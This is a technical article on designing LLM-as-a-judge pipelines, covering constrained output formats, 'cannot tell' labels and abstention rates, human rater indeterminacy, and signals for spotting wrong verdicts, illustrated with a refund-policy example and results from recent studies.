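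The tests covered ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems and on a task of joining the last letters of several names. Under matched prompts, constrained answers were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics, for instance, rose from 90.4% to 93.9% when it reasoned freely before giving a constrained answer. The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers, rather than just enforcing the format, was 17.4 percentage points, which came from requiring exactly four letters when the task gave four names.

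Some of the improvement comes from how the answers were scored. Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on the mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON, because almost none of its unconstrained outputs met the required format. The scoring also rejected valid JSON wrapped in code-block marks, which many programs would accept.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Drafting gives the model room to work out the answer, so the gain from drafting doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models often did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON field, which they attributed to the prompt and format. A schema that leaves a judge no room to reason probably harms accuracy more than the mask does.

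Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test closer to judging, in which four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two labels left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised the fourth's from 94.6% to 94.8%. When the decoder permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. An operator should therefore permit the same label words that the prompt uses.

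### When the right answer is missing from the list

The test on film reviews assumes that every review is positive or negative. The proof makes a similar assumption, which Nguyen and colleagues consider easy to satisfy in practice because a schema can fix the format and leave the answer field open. An enum, however, limits that field to listed values. In the example above, if "cannot tell" is the right label for the kettle reply, an unconstrained judge would give it 60% of the time, and a judge with two labels never would.

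A constraint in effect adds information about the answer. The four-letter rule helps because the right answer always has four letters. A list of two labels implies that the judge can decide every reply from the input, which is false for the kettle reply.

Suppose a judge can decide 900 of 1,000 replies from the input, and "cannot tell" is the correct answer for the other 100. When its answers are unrestricted, it gets 92% of the decidable replies right and answers "cannot tell" for 60% of the rest, for a total of 888 correct answers. If it must choose between two labels that don't include "cannot tell", its accuracy rises to 94% on the decidable replies but falls to zero on the others, for a total of 846. An operator who tested the judge only on decidable replies would see a gain of two percentage points and miss the overall loss of 42 correct answers.

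Removing the constraint may not reveal the model's uncertainty. If the prompt allows only two labels, the model may put nearly all its probability on them, even for the kettle reply, making $Z$ close to 1. This is consistent with the film-review results, where the prompt called for exactly one of two words and adding the mask made almost no difference.

Reddy and colleagues show that a low $Z$ often reflects formatting, as with the opening brace, rather than doubt. If the judge gives a probability of 0.60 to starting with "Looking at the policy", $Z$ is 0.40, the same as if it had given 0.60 to "cannot tell". An operator who wants to use $Z$ as a warning should measure it where the label appears, after any fixed formatting, and check which words the decoder removed. Adding "cannot tell" to the list makes these checks unnecessary, although an extra label also changes how judges answer.

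### Human raters face the same restriction

Operators usually test a judge by asking people to label a sample of cases, taking the majority label as correct and counting how often the judge agrees. If those people also had to choose between two labels, the answer key leaves out their doubts. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this "forced choice" method with one that lets raters mark every option they find reasonable. They call the marked options a "response set". For the refund policy, the response set could be "violates", "complies" or both.

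Their model of ratings has three stages. Each rater has a response set that they would mark after careful reading. They may mark a different one by mistake. If they have to give a single answer, they then pick one option from the set they marked. In matrix form,

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ holds the share of raters with each careful response set, $E$ describes mistakes, $F$ describes how people pick one option from a set, and $O$ holds the shares that choose each option. With two labels and no mistakes, this reduces to

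$$O_{\text{violates}}=\theta_{\text{violates only}}+f\,\theta_{\text{both}},$$

where $f$ is the share of undecided raters who pick "violates".

Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose "violates" and 50 choose "complies". Each rater may accept only the label they chose. Or the 50 who chose "complies" may accept both labels, in which case all 100 find "violates" reasonable. The counts are the same either way, because the share choosing "complies" can include both raters who accept only that label and raters who accept either. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't recover the response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) when there are more possible sets than options, even if raters make no mistakes.

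This can lead an operator to pick the wrong judge. If undecided people tend to pick "complies" and an undecided judge picks "violates", the judge will appear to disagree with them on replies where both would accept either label. Another judge may score higher because it breaks ties the way people do, even if it applies the policy less accurately.

Guerdan and colleagues examined the problem using Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They compared five models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small. The data contained only forced choices and didn't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often raters in this combined group would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each model's ratings and the human ratings led to the same decision to allow or suppress a comment.

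The usual method always chose Sonnet 3.5. If 30% of the combined group would also have accepted "toxic", Sonnet matched the human decision on 55% of comments and Mistral Small on 84%, so the usual method chose a judge that did 34% worse. At assumed shares of 20% or less, however, Sonnet was the best choice. At zero, a measure based on response sets chose Mistral Small, which matched only 6% of the decisions, against 61% for Sonnet. The result therefore depends heavily on a figure that nobody had measured in people. The researchers support the 30% by citing the corresponding figures for Sonnet (32%) and Mistral Small (44%), but the other three models had 11% or less.

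The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), is stronger evidence because it covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It finds that a judge chosen by the usual method can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. That is the worst case, so the typical loss is smaller.

An inexpensive remedy for human ratings is to have raters mark response sets, or to add a "maybe" option to the form with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per item with this option worked as well as three without it.

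### Formats that keep more of the doubt

The judge's own output can also carry more than a single label. The table shows what the kettle reply might produce under five formats.

| Format | Possible output for the kettle reply | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| One label | "violates" | hold the reply |
| Token probabilities after masking | 0.75 and 0.25 | apply a threshold, without seeing $Z$ |
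| A separate number for each label | 0.30 and 0.10 | escalate because neither number is high |
| A set of labels | both | escalate because there is more than one |
| Reasoning, then one label | "No approval record is attached", then "violates" | hold the reply, unless the code also uses the reasoning |

Separate numbers preserve the information in $Z$ only if the schema doesn't make them add up to 1. Without that constraint, the kettle reply leaves 0.60 unassigned. The operator can also use the numbers to rank cases and set a threshold that suits the reviewers' capacity. However, they are estimates that the model writes as text, and these can differ considerably from token probabilities.

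A response set requires no numbers, and the rule is easy to explain to reviewers: the code accepts a verdict when the set contains exactly one label and escalates otherwise. But a set provides no ranking, so the operator can't reduce the escalation rate by moving a threshold. A set with both labels also doesn't distinguish an ambiguous policy, which someone has to interpret, from a case like the kettle reply, which only needs a check of the approval records. Guerdan and colleagues tested response sets as a way to choose judges, so their results don't show how well sets would work for escalating cases.

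Reasoning before the label can improve the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on joining the last letters of eight names. It scored 62.7% when it reasoned in a JSON field, 70.5% when it reasoned freely and then gave a constrained answer in the same response, and 68.2% when a second call converted its free reasoning into the required format. Switching to a constrained answer within the same response added fewer than 15 tokens, while the second call nearly doubled token use.

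But reasoning can also make the label's probability less informative. In the equation example from Reddy and colleagues, the constrained model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.46. When the model had the draft in view, it gave the right answer a probability close to 1. A model that copied a wrong answer from a mistaken draft would probably give that answer a similar probability, so the probability may reflect agreement with the draft more than the chance of being right.

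The judge can combine these formats. It can reason freely about the kettle reply, note that the approval record is missing, and then fill in a constrained object with a separate number for each label. The constraint ensures that the code can read the object, and the code can escalate because both numbers are low.

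## What happens when the list includes "cannot tell"?

If "cannot tell" isn't on the list, a judge can express doubt only in prose, where software may miss it. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, Llama 3.3 70B read other models' answers and flagged those that abstained. It was correct on 94% of the answers it flagged but found only 75% of the abstentions. A listed label removes the need for this search, but judges may also choose it for cases they could have decided.

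### Abstention inflation

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this abstention inflation. They gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic puzzles, each with some facts and a statement to label "True" or "False". Half came from FLD, whose machine-generated puzzles need up to 20 steps of deduction, and half from FOLIO, which uses ordinary language and needs fewer steps. The facts settled every statement, so "Unknown" was always wrong when the researchers added it as a third option. The table gives the averages.

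| Options | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False | 79.3% | 20.7% | – |
| True, False, Unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, from 61.9% to 23.2%. The model chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of those puzzles. On FOLIO, the three models chose it for 15% to 22% of the puzzles.

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option barely changed results on multiple-choice questions. Across four sets of questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of any set. The lettered format doesn't explain the difference, because relabelling the logic puzzles' options as A, B and C had little effect.

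Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" also had little effect on the abstention rate. Even the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" shifted it by at most 6.2 points, and one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to another place in the list shifted the rate by at most 4.1 points. When the researchers ran the abandoned puzzles three more times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times for 66% of them, so retrying would not have produced verdicts for most of them.

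Finally, the researchers removed the "cannot tell" option and asked the models again about the puzzles they had abstained on. They got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that much of the abstention is an artifact of the prompt, and that it comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. Among the smaller Gemma models, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the untuned ones. The difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters, so larger judges may have less of this problem.

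### How much of it is an artifact?

The 66% is less impressive than it looks, because a coin flip would get 50%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $\alpha$ of the abandoned puzzles and guesses on the rest. Then

$$0.66=\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha=2\times 0.66-1=0.32.$$

By this estimate, the models could have solved, without guessing, about a third of the puzzles they abandoned. Ling and colleagues give the same estimate and call it a lower bound. But besides removing an option, the retry told the model to pay more attention and that the puzzle could be reasoned out, so some of the correct answers may come from the second attempt or the hint. The results also ranged from 83.4% for one combination of model and dataset to 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

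The original run, which had no such hint, suggests a lower figure. Adding "Unknown" reduced the number of right answers by 19.8 and wrong answers by 14.7 per 100 puzzles. If the other answers stayed the same, the models had originally been right on 57% (19.8/34.5) of the puzzles they later answered "Unknown", compared with 79% of all puzzles. The same correction for guessing suggests they knew the answers to about 15% of those puzzles.

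So the models abstained mostly on puzzles where they were close to guessing. At a coverage of about 66%, selective risk fell from 21% to 9%. Plain accuracy doesn't show this improvement because it counts an abstention as an error. With the earlier penalties of 5 for an error and 1 for a review by someone who is always right, the total penalty per 100 puzzles would fall from about 104 to about 65.

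The random-word test also has a weakness. When the researchers added the third option to the FLD puzzles, they changed the instruction from asking whether the statement was true or false to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined", and the random-word prompts kept this wording. A model that finds a statement undetermined, and can choose only "True", "False" or "Cerulean", has one label left for that answer. The test shows that models can work out what an odd label is for, but not that any extra option makes them abstain. Adding "Cerulean" without the word "undetermined" would test this better. The multiple-choice prompts didn't mention undetermined answers, which may partly explain why those results barely changed.

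One of the paper's examples shows how a model can get the right label without the right reasoning. The premises imply that Jack is human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone, so "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4-nano noticed only that nothing in the premises makes Jack an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". It hadn't disproved the statement, because it had missed the step that rules out the phone, though Ling and colleagues say its reasoning had already reached "False". With only two labels to choose from, a model with the same incomplete argument would probably answer "False" and be marked right. If most of the abandoned puzzles were false, answering "False" whenever it couldn't find a proof would be enough to push its accuracy on them above 50%.

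The models do abstain too often, though. Ling and colleagues also tested puzzles for which "Unknown" was the correct answer, and the models chose it for 85.1% of them, compared with 34.5% of the puzzles with a definite answer. Even with that gap, most abstentions may fall on decidable cases when undecidable ones are rare. Suppose a support judge had the same rates, and 500 of the 10,000 replies it judged each day were undecidable. It would abstain on about 426 of those and about 3,278 of the others, so only 12% of its abstentions would be on undecidable replies. These exact figures aren't a reliable basis for planning, because the models ran on a partner company's servers and the researchers report that they performed very differently from the public versions.

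### Evidence that the label carries information

A direct way to test an abstain label is to damage the input and see whether the judge abstains. Lee, Park and Im (2026) did this in *MM-JudgeBias* with judges that grade answers to questions about images. They let three judges return "N/A" instead of a score from 1 to 10, and recorded how often each did so.

| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
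|---|---|---|---|
| Question deleted and image blacked out | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Question deleted | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Image blacked out | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes | 0% | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The judges almost never abstained after harmless changes, such as an added caption or a slightly altered picture, so an "N/A" was a strong sign that something was wrong with the input. Getting a score was much weaker evidence that the input was sound. When the image was blacked out, GPT-5 mini still gave a score more than 90% of the time, and on average those scores fell only 12% of the way to the minimum. The blacked-out image is the closest parallel to the kettle reply, which also lacks the deciding evidence.

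Some of the low abstention rates are reasonable. When the researchers swapped in an unrelated question, GPT-5 mini never abstained, but it cut its scores almost to the minimum. An answer to the wrong question deserves a low grade, so the model didn't need to abstain.

Another test is to compare a judge's abstentions with people's. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. One criterion asked whether a chatbot recovers from its errors. Five people had rated each of 25 dialogues, and 23% of their ratings were "N/A", mostly with a note that the chatbot had made no error. Jev tended to give "N/A" a higher probability when more people had chosen it (rank correlation 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). It abstained on all seven dialogues with at least two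 human "N/A" answers, on seven of the eight with one, and on three of the ten with none.

Jev also mostly reserved "N/A" for error recovery, where it belonged, giving it an average probability of 0.57 there and below 0.02 on 32 of the other 34 criteria. However, the sample is small, and Jev was wrong on all eight dialogues where it did not abstain. It answered "No" each time, while the human ratings averaged "Somewhat" or "Yes". Those averages excluded "N/A" answers, so they probably came mainly from people who had seen an error and a recovery. The language-model judges in the study mostly abstained on the same dialogues as Jev, but this agreement adds little evidence because they also tended to make the same mistakes.

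Models can also abstain too rarely. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the correct one. The prompt told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid, and set a penalty for choosing any of the remaining options. To rule out ignorance, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option for 12.8% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 for 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano for 45.5%. On a smaller set covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini's figure was 42.2%.

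Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed these rates by less than two percentage points for every model. The instruction had a much larger effect. For Gemini-3.0-Flash, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, and 9.1% when it mentioned both. A general instruction about uncertainty did no better than the penalty alone for that model, at 32.5%.

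The models in these studies abstained too often on logic puzzles and too rarely on multiple-choice questions with no right answer. The number of abstentions alone is therefore a poor guide to how many cases are undecidable. An operator has to measure the judge's abstention rate separately on cases with and without a correct verdict. It also helps to describe the circumstances that call for abstention, as Kim and Jung's best prompt did, rather than ask for caution in general.

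### Four reasons behind one label

A judge may have different reasons for answering "cannot tell", and each needs a different response.

| Reason | Example from the refund pipeline | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The input doesn't show whether a supervisor approved the refund | Fetch the approval record and ask again |
| Ambiguous rule | The customer ordered 34 days ago and paid 28 days ago, and the policy doesn't define "purchase" | Have the policy's owner settle the rule |
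| Out of scope | The reply only gives a shop's opening hours | Record that the refund rule doesn't apply |
| Judge not able enough | The reply combines several part-refunds and dates, and the judge loses track | Send the case to a stronger judge |

A pipeline that receives only "cannot tell" has to treat these cases alike. If it sends them all to a stronger model, that model may resolve the part-refund cases, but it still won't have access to the supervisor's approval. If it sends them all to people, those people will spend time on opening hours and may each interpret "purchase" differently.

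Prompts often combine the reasons for abstaining as well. Lee and colleagues' instruction allowed "N/A" when the question or answer was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. Ling and colleagues suspect that training has the same problem. Training examples look the same whether the model abstains because the question has no answer or because it is too hard, so the model learns the same thing from both.

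The wording of an abstention label may affect what judges use it for. On 1,225 yes-or-no judgments of chemistry answers and medical advice, Rao and Callison-Burch offered the label CANNOT_ASSESS, described as meaning insufficient evidence and intended for rare use. No judge chose it. On graded scales, where the option read "Cannot assess / not applicable", the same judges used it, mostly when the criterion didn't apply. The wording may not be the cause, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways and the chemistry and medical cases may all have been decidable.

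*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the same researchers' paper on their grading software, reports a clearer case of confusion. They tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. One criterion, how specific the advice was, had an "N/A" label for questions that called for no advice, such as a request for a definition. The answer key used the label nine times and the judge used it 16 times, but they both used it on only six conversations, so ten of the judge's abstentions were wrong. Autorubric's current standard prompt reserves "N/A" for missing evidence, such as missing attachments or garbled text, whereas the answer key used it for questions outside the criterion's scope. An operator can avoid this mismatch by giving the judge and the people who write the answer key the same definition of "N/A".

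### A verdict with a separate reason

Instead of using a single abstain label, the judge can return two fields. For the kettle reply, it could return the verdict "cannot tell" with the reason "missing evidence", and the code could then fetch the approval record. Or the judge could always give its best verdict and use the second field for doubts, returning "violates" with "missing evidence". This second design keeps a verdict that a single abstain label would discard. The operator can later check how often such verdicts are right, and stop escalating cases with a kind of doubt that turns out to be harmless.

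UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* shows how a reason field works in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models. Each score can have a machine-readable reason, stored separately from the score and the written explanation. The standard reasons identify whose output failed: "refusal" and "no_response" refer to the model under test, and "grader_failed" to the judge. No standard reason covers a judge that works properly but can't decide. If the code that reads the verdict doesn't recognise "cannot tell", Inspect's built-in graders will record "grader_failed", as they do for garbled output. But the field accepts any text, so a developer can add "missing_evidence" or "ambiguous_rule".

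A pipeline can also check whether a case is decidable before requesting a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, describes such a design for legal disputes. The system first classifies each allegation as decidable or not. For each decidable allegation, it then drafts an outcome ("upheld", "dismissed" or "partially upheld") and a justification that may use only the facts and legal provisions it has already extracted.

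These designs depend on the judge correctly identifying why it can't decide, and the evidence that it can is discouraging. When models answered "Unknown" in a study by Ling and colleagues, the researchers asked them whether the puzzle was too difficult or the facts were insufficient. They answered that the facts were insufficient 94.6% to 100% of the time, although every puzzle included enough facts to solve it. A pipeline that relied on this answer would search for records that don't exist instead of using a stronger judge. Autorubric requires a written explanation with every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review.

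A reason for answering "cannot tell" is more useful if code can check it. The schema could require the judge to name the missing item, such as "supervisor approval for this order", instead of accepting "missing evidence". The code can then look for the record. If it was in the input, the operator learns that the judge overlooked it.

In experiments so far, changing the wording or position of a single abstain label made little difference, but changing the instruction that comes with it made a large one. Ling and colleagues asked for reasons only in a follow-up question with two possible answers. None of these experiments compares a single abstain label with a format that has a verdict and a separate reason on the same cases. An operator could run that comparison with a few hundred replies whose verdict depends on an approval record. The judge would see each reply with and without the record,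 in both formats. The better format would produce more abstentions or warnings when the record is missing and fewer when it is present.

### How later code scores an abstention

When a judge abstains, the code that combines its verdicts determines how the abstention counts. Autorubric grades a text against a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as met, unmet or CANNOT_ASSESS, and offers four strategies for handling CANNOT_ASSESS verdicts. Suppose a reply is graded on ten equally weighted criteria, all describing desirable qualities. The judge marks six as met and two as unmet, and can't assess the other two.

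| Strategy | Treatment of the two unassessable criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | leave them out: 6/8 | 0.75 |
| PARTIAL | give half credit: 7/10 | 0.70 |
| ZERO | give no credit: 6/10 | 0.60 |
| FAIL | count them as failed: 6/10 | 0.60 |

If the pass mark is 0.72, the reply passes under SKIP and fails under the other three, although the judge's output is the same. Skipping assumes that the unassessable criteria would have been met at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful if judges tend to abstain on the harder ones. It can also reward abstention, since changing one of the two "unmet" verdicts to CANNOT_ASSESS would raise the score to 6/7, or 0.86.

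A safer method is to calculate the range of possible scores. If both unassessable criteria are unmet, the score is 0.60, and if both are met, it is 0.80. With a pass mark of 0.50 or 0.90, the abstentions can't change the result, so the code can return a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 0.72, they could change it, so the reply should go to the fallback judge.

In Autorubric, a penalty criterion describes an error and has a negative weight. If the judge finds the error, the score drops by that weight. The maximum score depends only on the positive weights. Suppose the refund rule is a penalty criterion, "promises a refund that needed approval and didn't have it", on a list that also has positive criteria. If the judge can't assess it for the kettle reply, the default strategy skips it, so the score is the same as if the judge had found no violation. But if the judge can't assess any criterion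 on the list, the score is 0, the same as for a reply that meets none of its positive criteria.

Averages can also hide abstentions. Inspect leaves unscored results out of its metrics, so one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict give an accuracy of 0.5, based on two of the four cases. It also reports the number of unscored cases, but by default it counts them after averaging repeated runs. UK AISI gives the example of a case with one correct run and one unscored run, where the average is 1.0 and the unscored count is zero. If a team runs its support judge twice on a reply and the judge abstains in one of the two runs, the summary will show a full verdict, and only the individual run logs will show the abstention.

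## Which signals show that a verdict may be wrong?

A judge gives the same label, "violates", whether or not it has good grounds, so the pipeline needs a confidence signal to decide which verdicts to escalate. The table lists the main signals and what each requires.

| Signal | How the pipeline gets it | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | read the probability of the chosen label | one call, if the vendor returns probabilities |
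| Stated confidence | ask the judge for a number with its verdict | one call, slightly longer |
| Repeated samples | ask several times and count how often the most common label appears | one call per sample |
| Swapped order | show two candidates in both orders and average | two calls |
| Simulated annotators | show the judge a different reviewer's past labels in each call and average | one longer call per reviewer, plus the past labels |
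| Reasoning checks | test whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict | one call, plus labelled cases to fit a formula |

### Label probability

The simplest signal is the probability of the label the judge chose, which is 0.75 for the kettle reply after masking. It doesn't raise the price of a call, but many vendors no longer provide it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned token probabilities for Claude, Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

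Even when label probabilities are available, they may be of little use for identifying wrong verdicts. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked claims and summaries against source texts, writing an analysis and then a verdict in JSON. Over 99% of the label probabilities were above 0.999, and their AUROC for distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.37 on news summaries, 0.52 on general claims and 0.51 on scientific claims. As in the earlier equation example, the written analysis had probably determined the answer before the model reached the label.

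This doesn't happen everywhere. On seven checks from a production system at Indeed, the recruitment company where Qi and colleagues work, the same model's label probabilities had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.995. An operator can find out which situation applies by plotting the probabilities for just a few hundred labelled replies.

### Stated confidence

Any model can state its confidence as a number next to its verdict, so this signal works with every vendor. The usual complaint is overconfidence. Hsiao tried to reduce it by adding to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding. The judgment still takes only one call.

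Hsiao tested the prompt with ten models on 2,700 examples of checking text for factual errors. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of right verdicts, fell for every model. It fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The warning accounted for nearly all of the reduction, since arguing both sides on its own changed calibration error by at most 0.2 percentage points. The full prompt lowered balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones.

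Hsiao's measures don't include error ranking, so the warning may only have lowered all the confidence scores by a similar amount. Some evidence of better ranking comes from a different task, grading summaries. Stated confidence agreed increasingly closely with human ratings across four GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The main alternative, an average of the possible grades weighted by their token probabilities, did not improve steadily.

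### Repeated samples and swapped order

A pipeline can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that return the most common label as the confidence score. If three of five runs label the kettle reply "violates", the confidence is 0.60. This requires some randomness in the model's output, which some vendors don't let the operator control for reasoning models.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models grade each response ten times. The most consistent models gave their own most common grade in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in 40% to 50%. The scales had five or ten points, so verdicts with two labels should vary less. Variation is a useful signal only if it is greater on the cases the judge gets wrong. When Qi and colleagues sampled five lines of reasoning per case, agreement between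 them had an AUROC of 0.65 on news summaries and 0.58 on general claims, and the sampling took five times as much computation as a single verdict.

When a judge compares two candidates, the pipeline can swap their order instead. Let $p_1(A,B)$ be the probability that the judge gives to whichever candidate comes first when A is shown before B. The averaged probability that A is better is

$$\bar p(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_1(A,B)+1-p_1(B,A)\big].$$

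Suppose the judge chooses between two draft replies to the kettle customer. It gives draft A 0.85 when A comes first, but gives draft B 0.65 when B comes first, which leaves 0.35 for A. The average for A is (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 0.60. A single call with A first would have returned 0.85 without showing that the preference depends on the order. If the judge labels one reply at a time, there are no candidates to swap, but the pipeline could change the order of the labels or of the policy's rules.

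### Simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a signal that imitates the practice of asking several people. The operator collects $K$ labelled examples from each of $N$ human annotators and calls the judge $N$ times, each time with one person's examples in the prompt. The confidence is the highest average label probability:

$$c(x)=\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from annotator } j\big).$$

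Given examples from five support reviewers, one reviewer per call, the judge might give "violates" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20 for the kettle reply. The average is 0.64, which is low because the simulated reviewers disagree. The method needs access to label probabilities and five calls with longer prompts.

Jung and colleagues compared the signals on two sets of human preferences, AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries), counting a verdict as right if it matched the majority of annotators. The table shows their results for GPT-4-turbo with five annotators and five examples each, including a control with randomly labeled examples.

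| Signal | Calibration error, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | Calibration error, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators, real labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators did best on every measure, and stated confidence was barely better than chance at ranking errors. Sampling several lines of reasoning and grouping them by meaning did about as well as the first two signals, despite taking more computation.

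In the control, however, examples with random labels produced roughly four fifths of the improvement over label probability on AlpacaEval, on both measures. Much of the benefit there probably comes from averaging over five different prompts, which an operator could do without any reviewers' labels. On TL;DR, random labels produced three quarters of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking, so the real preferences did matter there.

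The method also helped weaker judges. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, AUROC on AlpacaEval rose from 0.457, worse than chance, to 0.632. Jung and colleagues used the signal in a procedure that guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. The guarantee holds for weaker signals too, but a better signal lets the pipeline accept more verdicts.

### Checking the reasoning

When a judge explains its verdict, the explanation can also be checked for signs of error. Qi and colleagues compute three quantities from the reasoning: the share of steps that support the final verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and the share of quoted passages that occur in the source. They combine these with simple counts, such as the number of hedging words, in a formula fitted to labelled cases. The formula's AUROC was 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the same three benchmarks where label probability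 was close to useless.

These checks find verdicts that contradict their own reasoning, so they miss errors where the reasoning is consistent but incomplete. For the kettle reply, the judge might note that it found no supervisor approval and conclude "violates". That reasoning is consistent, but the verdict is wrong if the approval exists outside the input.

The method also did badly on Indeed's own check for overpromising, which is perhaps the closest to the refund rule. Its AUROC was 0.46, against 0.74 for stated confidence. The judge made only about 19 errors on that check, so both figures are uncertain.

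### A judge that returns only probabilities

The most detailed recent measurements concern Jev, the commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 14 language models and two reward models, which score answers without following written instructions. The language models received the same cases and had to return a verdict and a probability for every label, with no explanation. Confidence was the highest label probability, which Jev produces as part of its normal output and the language models had to estimate and state in their answers.

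The main tests were 1,500 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 3,000 answers from HaluEval that the judge had to check against supplied evidence. Jev was right on 92.5% of the RewardBench pairs, 78.6% of the JudgeBench pairs and 87.3% of the HaluEval answers. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge in the study, scored 92.5%, 93.1% and 88.4% on the same tests. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra about 12 dollars.

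Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, using the average of both orders for pairs. Across all three benchmarks, Jev was right on 55% of the 214 cases where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% of the 2,332 cases where its confidence was 1. This is why Li and colleagues could pair Jev with GPT-6 and keep most of the savings.

The HaluEval figure partly reflects mistakes in the benchmark. Li and colleagues had people re-examine disputed labels for 240 of the answers, without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Jev had 30 errors under the original labels, and only 10 of them were still errors after the corrections. An operator who tests a confidence signal against careless labels will also count some correct, confident verdicts as failures.

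Jev's ranking was also weaker on other kinds of task. In a later test by Li and colleagues, AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81 on pairs about knowledge, mathematics and code, but 0.57 on pairs that tested whether an answer followed explicit formatting instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch measured 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets of criteria with graded scales, and 0.49 on a set of learners' essays. A support team therefore can't assume a signal that works for comparing chatbot answers will also work for checking refund rules.

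### Stated confidence in recent models

The same study tests stated confidence in recent reasoning models. The table shows AUROC for selected judges, with one call per case. Jev's figures here aren't averaged over the two orders, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.827 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.628 | 0.538 | 0.466 |
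| GPT-4.1 | 0.698 | 0.599 | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.803 |
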